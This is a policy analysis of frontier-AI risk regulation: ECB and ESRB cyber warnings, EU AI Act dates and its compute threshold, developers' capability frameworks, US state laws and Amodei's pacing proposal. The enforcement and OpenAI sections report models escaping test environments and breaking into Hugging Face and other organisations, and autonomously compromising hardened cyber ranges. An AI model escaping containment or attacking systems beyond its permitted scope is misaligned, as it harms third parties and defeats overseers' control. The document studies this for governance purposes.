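The ESRB issues warnings to authorities and, unlike the ECB, does not supervise banks. It concluded that the new models could find flaws, write working exploits and carry out whole attacks by themselves, and it called this a source of systemic risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). It asked the relevant authorities to reflect the risk in their supervision. The ESRB adopted the warning on 25 June but published it on 7 July,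 the same day as the ECB's letter, so banks received the explanation of the risk together with the ECB's demand.

### American restraint

Pape reported that, as of the end of May, American bank regulators had set no formal expectations about the new threat. The OCC's instruction to put material financial risks ahead of process and documentation helps explain this, because a letter asking every bank for a plan would have conflicted with it.

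Washington put more effort into the software itself. In June, President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws. This approach has an advantage over a demand addressed to banks, because a software maker can write one patch that every bank can use, including small banks that could never have found the flaw. But the patch protects only the banks that install it, and a clearinghouse could speed up the supply of patches without making slow banks install them any sooner.

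There is a reasonable case for letting banks set their own timetable. Large banks have strong reasons to avoid a costly breach, and they know their systems better than an examiner does. A bank asked for a plan may also divert its best people to writing something that will satisfy the supervisor. The case is weaker where others bear part of the loss from a bank's failure. An attack that stops one bank's payments also harms its customers and the banks waiting for their money, and the bank has little reason to spend enough to prevent that harm.

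### How far the models moved in the meantime

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. This one imitated a company with systems hardened against attack, and the institute had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

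The median cost per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost less than $17,000, which an ordinary criminal group could easily afford. Until recently, only a well-funded team could have considered attacking so many hardened networks at once.

The result overstates the immediate danger to a bank in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a bank that monitors its systems might notice such an attack and stop it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping attackers. But repeated success on a hardened network came only about seven months after Mythos succeeded on a weak one, and the attacks cost little enough that an attacker could afford many failures.

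The institute published these results 31 days after the banks' plans were due and before the ECB had finished assessing the plans. Suppose a bank had decided in September to cut its patching time for exposed machines from four weeks to two by mid-2027. That target may have looked ambitious at the time. By December, its supervisors would have had good reason to ask for a shorter limit and an earlier date, even though the bank had done what the letter requested.

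If attackers became more capable, most of the measures in the letter would still be right, since network divisions and tested backups would be more valuable, but the dates would be outdated. The ECB left itself some room to respond, because its teams will monitor each bank's progress and Buch mentioned further workshops that could depend on developments in frontier AI. But she did not say what kind of development would lead the ECB to ask for faster work. The ECB could have asked each bank to mark in its plan which measures it would bring forward if attackers improved sharply, and how quickly it could do so. That would have added a page or two to each plan and avoided a second round of planning.

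### Whether a dated demand was worth making

Supporters of fixed deadlines can point out that they are easy to check and hard for a board to ignore. The ECB could know within a day of 31 October which banks had no plan, whereas APRA would have had to examine firms one by one to find out which had responded to its letter. A deadline also helps a bank's head of security, who can tell the board that the supervisor expects a funded programme by the autumn.

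Writing a plan for patching takes a much larger share of security specialists' time away from patching at a small bank than at a large one. Suppose a plan takes 20 weeks of specialists' work. A bank with five specialists has about 80 working weeks available between July and the end of October, so the plan uses a quarter of them. A bank with 100 specialists has about 1,600, so even a plan that takes twice as much work uses only 2.5% of them.

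The ECB limited this problem by writing only to the banks it supervises directly, which are mostly large. Thousands of smaller European banks had no plan due in October unless a national supervisor asked for one. They avoided the paperwork and the pressure to plan, although ESRB staff had sketched a scenario in which criminals attack smaller banks first. The ESAs' objection to uniform treatment is persuasive for expensive tools such as continuous AI-driven scanning, but much less so for a short plan, because a supervisor can easily adjust its length and detail to the size of the bank.

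Fair access to good defensive models is a harder problem. Buch suggested that banks consider AI tools for finding flaws, and the British authorities encouraged AI-enabled defences that could match the speed of attacks. Supervisors can recommend these tools, but developers decide who may use their strongest models and at what price. A developer that fears misuse has good reason to start with a few trusted customers, which are more likely to be large banks than regional ones. Banks outside that group must look for their flaws with a weaker model than the one an attacker may eventually obtain.

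Unequal access to tools would matter less if the banks with the best ones reported the flaws they found to the makers of shared software, because the resulting patches would protect other banks too. Such reports would not help with software that a bank has written for itself. Unequal access is a reason not to set one early date by which every bank must have found and fixed its flaws, since some would miss it because they could not buy the tools they needed. Supervisors could still reasonably ask every bank for a plan.

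It is also not an argument against setting a fixed date for the most basic short-term work. A bank of any size can list the machines it exposes to the internet, and the unsupported software running on them, without a frontier model. The ECB could have asked for that list by the end of August and the full plan by October. Supervisors could then have checked a sample of the lists against what an outsider can see on the internet, and banks would have begun closing unnecessary openings two months before their plans were due.

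## The EU AI Act: fixed dates, their postponement and a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, a law adopted in June 2024, puts duties on the companies that develop, sell or use AI, whereas the ECB's letter dealt with what attackers might do to banks with AI models. Legislators set calendar dates for most of these duties. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, they made the strictest duties depend on how much computation the developer used in training.

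### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the original dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and set the revised dates.

| Type of duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
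|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices, such as manipulative systems | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on AI-made sexual images from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Labels and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; older ones had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks |
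| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for loans | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators explained the order in the Act's preamble. They put the bans first because they considered the risks of the banned practices unacceptable, and gave general-purpose models an early date because the technology was advancing quickly. The rules for high-risk systems came later, after governments had time to appoint authorities and approve the bodies that would certify some of those systems.

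The preamble doesn't explain why the Act uses calendar dates, probably because EU product laws usually do. A company that sells software in 27 countries has to know which rules apply on the day of sale, and a fixed date is the same for every seller and requires no measurement. The harm from a biased hiring program also doesn't begin at a particular level of technical ability, so there was no obvious capability to use as a trigger.

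### Late standards and the Commission's trigger

The Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and its developer must manage risks throughout the system's life. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC were supposed to turn these duties into technical specifications. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but if they do, authorities presume that they comply with the parts of the law the standards cover.

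The standards organisations missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline, and governments were slow to appoint their authorities. On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first high-risk duties were due, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to replace the fixed dates with a trigger. The Commission would decide when adequate support for compliance was available, which could mean standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Duties for the listed uses would start six months after that decision, and duties for AI in regulated products 12 months after it. Even without a decision, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

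If the Commission had found the support adequate on 1 March 2027, a bank's loan-scoring program would have had to comply from 1 September 2027 and AI in a medical device from 1 March 2028. If the decision had come on 1 August 2027, the six months would have ended in February 2028, so the loan program would have had to comply from the backstop date of 2 December 2027 instead. Any decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the listed uses.

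This depended on how ready the supporting documents were, not on how dangerous the systems had become, so it was not a capability trigger. It did deal with a problem that fixed dates had caused under DORA. The detailed rules were late, but the authorities kept the law's date, so financial firms had to prepare from drafts.

### How legislators turned the backstops into the deadline

Parliament and the Council both rejected the trigger and kept the backstop dates as fixed deadlines. The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later (Inside Privacy, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists 2 December 2027 as the deadline for the uses named in the Act.

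The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its preamble says that the Commission should have the standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the dates stay the same if it does not.

The high-risk duties therefore start on the latest dates the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready earlier. In the example above, the duties would start three months later for the loan-scoring program than under the Commission's proposal, and five months later for the medical device.

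### Certainty for firms

The main argument for dropping the trigger was that companies needed certainty about their deadlines. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), written by the law firm William Fry for its clients, pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would make its decision. A company that waited for the decision before starting would have had only six months to test a system, document it and perhaps redesign it, and would probably have finished late.

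William Fry also gave the argument for a trigger, which avoids a period when companies must obey a law that has no technical standards yet. This was a serious problem for systems that need an outside certificate, because a company cannot get one if no government has approved a body to issue it. It was less serious for most of the listed uses, where the Act lets developers assess their own systems. Those developers could have worked from the text of the law, at some risk of redoing the work later. Yet legislators postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months and those for products, which more often need a certificate, by 12.

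Because of how legislators made the change, companies could not be sure for eight months whether the August 2026 deadline would hold. The Spanish law firm Garrigues wrote in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that the publication came "at the very last minute". William Fry had advised its clients to keep preparing. Companies that followed that advice spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that gambled on a postponement lost nothing. Companies are likely to remember this as December 2027 approaches.

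### Incentives to delay, and exposure in the meantime

A trigger tied to standards gives companies a reason to want the standards late, and industry experts do much of the drafting. There is no good evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The Commission's proposal included backstop dates, which limited how much companies could gain from a delay, and it would have let the Commission rely on its own guidelines if the standards committees were too slow.

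Fixed dates remove this incentive only if companies believe the dates will hold. Legislators have already postponed the duties once because the standards were late, so they would find it hard to refuse a second postponement if the standards were late again in 2027.

The postponement also leaves people less protected for longer. If a faulty program rejects someone for a job or a loan in early 2027, data protection and discrimination law will still apply, but the developer will not yet have had to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, testing and human oversight.

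Some of this exposure will outlast the new dates. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment program launched in October 2027 will escape the duties until its developer significantly changes its design, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers often change AI products, so many products will lose the exemption fairly soon, but the exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid significant changes.

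The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not prepare an impact assessment, saying it had no policy options to compare meaningfully. That reason is hard to accept for the timetable, since Parliament and the Council soon chose between two obvious options: a trigger with backstop dates, or fixed dates alone.

### The compute threshold

The duties for general-purpose models have a different kind of trigger, and legislators did not postpone them. The Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train it.

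Developers usually estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

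Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model is therefore nearly four times over the threshold.

A developer can also use its hardware specifications to estimate, before training starts, when a model will cross the threshold. Suppose it trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and cross the threshold after about 29 days.

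Under the notification rule, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. In the example, a company that had committed to a 60-day training run would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision and could not wait until day 29.

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and tampering, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, which include help with chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*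 (2026).

The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's results on capability tests and its number of users.

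The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. After it adopts an amendment, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. By contrast, the omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though legislators were hurrying to meet a deadline. The Commission's omnibus proposal left the threshold at 10^25.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

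A capital ratio often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble, but a developer knows its computing budget before the model exists. The amount of compute is also easy to calculate, and a training run of this size is hard to hide completely because the chips and electricity cost so much. Most small companies can't afford such a run, so the duties don't apply to them. However, the developer reports its own compute, as a bank reports its own capital.

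Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 above the 10^25 threshold in 2023, before legislators adopted the Act. For the largest developers, the threshold therefore determined only who had to comply, and their obligations began on a fixed date, 2 August 2025. Crossing the threshold determines when obligations begin only for companies that cross it later.

The main weakness of compute as a proxy for capability is that developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in August 2024 would take about an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^24, in August 2026.

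The V3 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet V3 beat the Llama model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer when someone uses it. The threshold counts computation used to improve a model before release, including training that teaches it to reason, but not computation used to answer questions. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long users run them on each question.

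Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the compute measure even less precise. The Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate such training data. It is less clear whether the developer must also count the much larger amount used to train the original model, particularly if another company trained it. A distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities and stay well below the 10^25 threshold.

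The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations by June 2025. The true figure was probably higher by 2026, although the website Tech Jack Solutions still gave it as "30+" that year, apparently from Epoch AI's data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. It also considers a threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, which would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

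A moving threshold would keep the list short, but it would release a developer from its duties for a model because a competitor had built a bigger one, even though the first model was no safer. Such a threshold is sensible for deciding which models the Commission should examine first, but less so for deciding which developers must assess their risks.

If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer can ask the Commission to exempt it, which mostly means paperwork for a company that could afford the training run. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to notice and designate it, and by then people may have been using it for months. This difference favours a low threshold, provided the Commission has enough staff to handle the notifications. It also means compute is more useful for identifying which developers to watch than for determining when a model has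 become dangerous.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission's AI Office spent that year helping companies comply and holding what it called "technical compliance dialogues". Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers, but not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

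On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission soon faced a difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares adds that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a report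 required under the Act about an earlier escape in May.

Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered the security of their test environments, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models.

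By early December the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission needs to know what happened before it accuses anyone, and four months is not long for a legal investigation. But the incidents came faster than that, and the developers kept building models throughout. The code of practice may have an effect sooner. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their commitments under the code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

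### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests.

The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

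Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market. Some of the Commission's powers fit that description. For example, an order to withdraw a model from sale achieves nothing if the company has never sold it. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient and that the AI Office mainly needs political support, money and technical expertise.

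The text offers some support to each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's computers has affected the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. The exemption would also help a developer less if the model under test was already on sale. In November 2025, after consultations showed that guidance on the research exemptions was needed, the Commission promised to prioritise work on it.

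The dispute affects when the compute threshold takes effect. If the Commission is right, a developer has to manage the risks from the first day of a large enough training run, while it can still change its plans. If the companies are right, most of the duties begin only when the developer releases the model, even though it may know months earlier that the model will cross the threshold and may have to notify the Commission. A company that kept its most capable model for internal use might never face those duties for that model.

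## Capability thresholds for AI developers: company frameworks, state laws and the 2026 proposals

The EU's compute threshold identifies large models without measuring what they can do, and it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The leading developers' own rules address both gaps. They tie safeguards to a model's tested abilities, and some apply before anyone outside the company can use the model.

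### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do a stated dangerous thing, the developer will have a stated safeguard in place before going further. A developer might promise, for example, that if a model can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model without filters that block such help. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

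The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large developers, explains that developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, and then test for them. In one such test, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed alone and 25 of 100 succeed with the model. The model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the developer needs to have decided beforehand whether that increase is enough to require the safeguards.

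Under an ordinary deadline, a bank keeps operating while it repairs a weakness, so its customers stay exposed until it finishes. Under an if-then commitment, the developer holds the model back until the safeguard is ready. Nobody has to estimate how long the safeguard will take to build, and a slow developer loses revenue. This is an advantage over the ECB's approach to cyber risk, but it depends on the developer noticing the capability in time and being willing to stop when stopping is expensive.

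### What three companies promise

| Developer and document | Thresholds | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) | Include help with chemical and biological weapons, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Company leadership, including a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Planned safeguards and published risk reports, with outside review |
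| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Internal safety councils | A reasoned case that the risk is acceptable before release and, for advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use |

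OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

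Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below the capability level it considers dangerous. If the gap is wide enough, the company has time to prepare before a later model reaches that level. This framework comes closest of the three to allowing time for compliance, although the length of the warning depends on how fast later models improve.

All three companies assess their own models. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet certain conditions, such as publicly disclosing the adjustment, but its standard could still fall towards that of its least careful competitor.

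### Anthropic's early trigger and its dropped promise

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model.

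Anthropic had in effect changed the trigger for safeguards from proof that a model was dangerous to a lack of proof that it was safe. This makes sense when measurements have a wide margin of error, because an unnecessary filter uses some computing power and inconveniences some biologists, whereas a missing one could contribute to mass deaths. The precaution was also fairly cheap, since Anthropic could still sell the model.

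The original policy also included a more demanding promise, to pause training if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with plans for its own conduct and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It said it would delay development only if it was ahead of other developers and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

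One reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined government, might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic was also disappointed by the science of testing models. Models now scored too well on quick tests for those tests to rule out danger, but a high score did not prove that a model was dangerous. Longer studies could take so long that a stronger model arrived before the results.

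Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an early draft. He told Time magazine that the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Competition is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, though Anthropic must have known about its competitors in 2023. The promise was useful mainly because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. If a bank supervisor let each bank withdraw from its capital rules whenever rivals were lending more, the rules would soon stop constraining banks.

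In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. These were real sacrifices, but Anthropic chose the dates itself and can choose differently next time.

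### A threshold reached by forecast

Deciding whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for AI research can require fine judgement. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two otherwise would. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

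*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's assessment through its stock market filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

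METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, including the unpublished parts. The report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Nobody can measure the speed of AI research to within 2%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 can't show a difference in danger. A bank's capital ratio can also fall just above or below a threshold, but accountants agree on the units. Anthropic had to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

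Letting the company act on a forecast was sensible, because a trend in finished models appears only after the research that produced it. But it makes outside checking harder. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from the material METR could discuss, saying that confidential details could help competitors.

According to the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of reaching the threshold. Under its policy, the company plans to record AI development more closely, pursue ambitious security research and systematically test whether models behave as intended. None of these measures is an automatic stop. The rules that apply when a bank's capital falls below 2% are far more specific and include the number of days allowed for action.

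### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, Astra, has Critical abilities, its highest level for cybersecurity. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every run in which the model acted as an agent. It also halted any further work on Astra that did not meet these controls. It had tightened its controls similarly in June, when its models approached the top level for biology.

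On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Two days later OpenAI published the safety report on the finished model, GPT-6 Astra.

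OpenAI therefore took 27 days from its first warning to that report. The framework changed what happened inside the company well before release, which a rule about products on sale could not have done. It did not delay the release for long. Whether 27 days was long enough depends on how good the safeguards were, which cannot be judged from the dates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports tests for Critical cyber abilities and describes the model's internal use. The UK AI Security Institute's December results supported the Critical rating for both models, which broke into its hardest test network.

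The trigger had one serious timing failure, because OpenAI was exposed to the danger while it was still testing for it. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement, including the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, so the escapes do not show what a protected model would have done. But its framework required the strictest controls during development only for models rated Critical, and at the time OpenAI had rated no model above High.

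### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act started as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

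| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
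| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 combines several kinds of deadline. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The deadlines for incident reports run from an event, as CISA's patching deadlines do.

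None of these duties starts when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework. This gives some legal force, for the first time, to what developers had only promised voluntarily. It also gives them a reason to promise less, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague commitment. A company can also weaken its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change.

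The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during an evaluation, so OpenAI could at least argue that a similar event would not require a report. Supervisors learn most from near misses, but they may receive few reports of them under these laws.

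New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and has staff who are used to examining specific firms year after year. They will still need the technical knowledge to tell a sound capability test from a poor one.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, followed this on 30 November with an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable.

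The outline would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a newsletter account (Parekh, 2026). It has five parts. First, companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Second, government or licensed outside testers could block training as well as release. Third, evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, an arrangement modeled on bank supervision. Fourth, a waiting period would limit the use of new models to build their successors. Fifth, models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

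The waiting period deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, and those help build still better ones. Once a developer had a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it could not use that model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The proposal thus combines a capability trigger with a fixed period, and the period would protect people even if nobody knew in advance which safeguards would be necessary.

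Anthropic has begun an experimental 14-day wait, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security work. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers this hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

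Even those figures are upper limits, because they assume all progress stops during each wait. A developer could keep using its previous model, so researchers would lose only the new model's advantage over it. A series of small improvements might also escape the rule if none counted as "significantly greater", unless the agency compared each model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

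International competition is a harder problem. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days while Chinese developers kept working, two waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei proposes tighter export controls on chips to preserve the lead, but the plan would then depend on how well those controls work. Häggström would answer that a country doesn't win by being the first to lose control of a machine.

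David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Rich companies could also more easily afford testing and embedded evaluators.

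The charge applies less well to the waiting period. The wait would apply to whichever company has just built a much stronger model, so it would slow the leader and give followers time to catch up. Amodei also wants an agency to enforce it, which answers part of Karpf's objection. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Democrats, who made AI regulation a priority, take control of Congress in January.

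### Perplexity as a yardstick

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This required a common measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity on 22 November.

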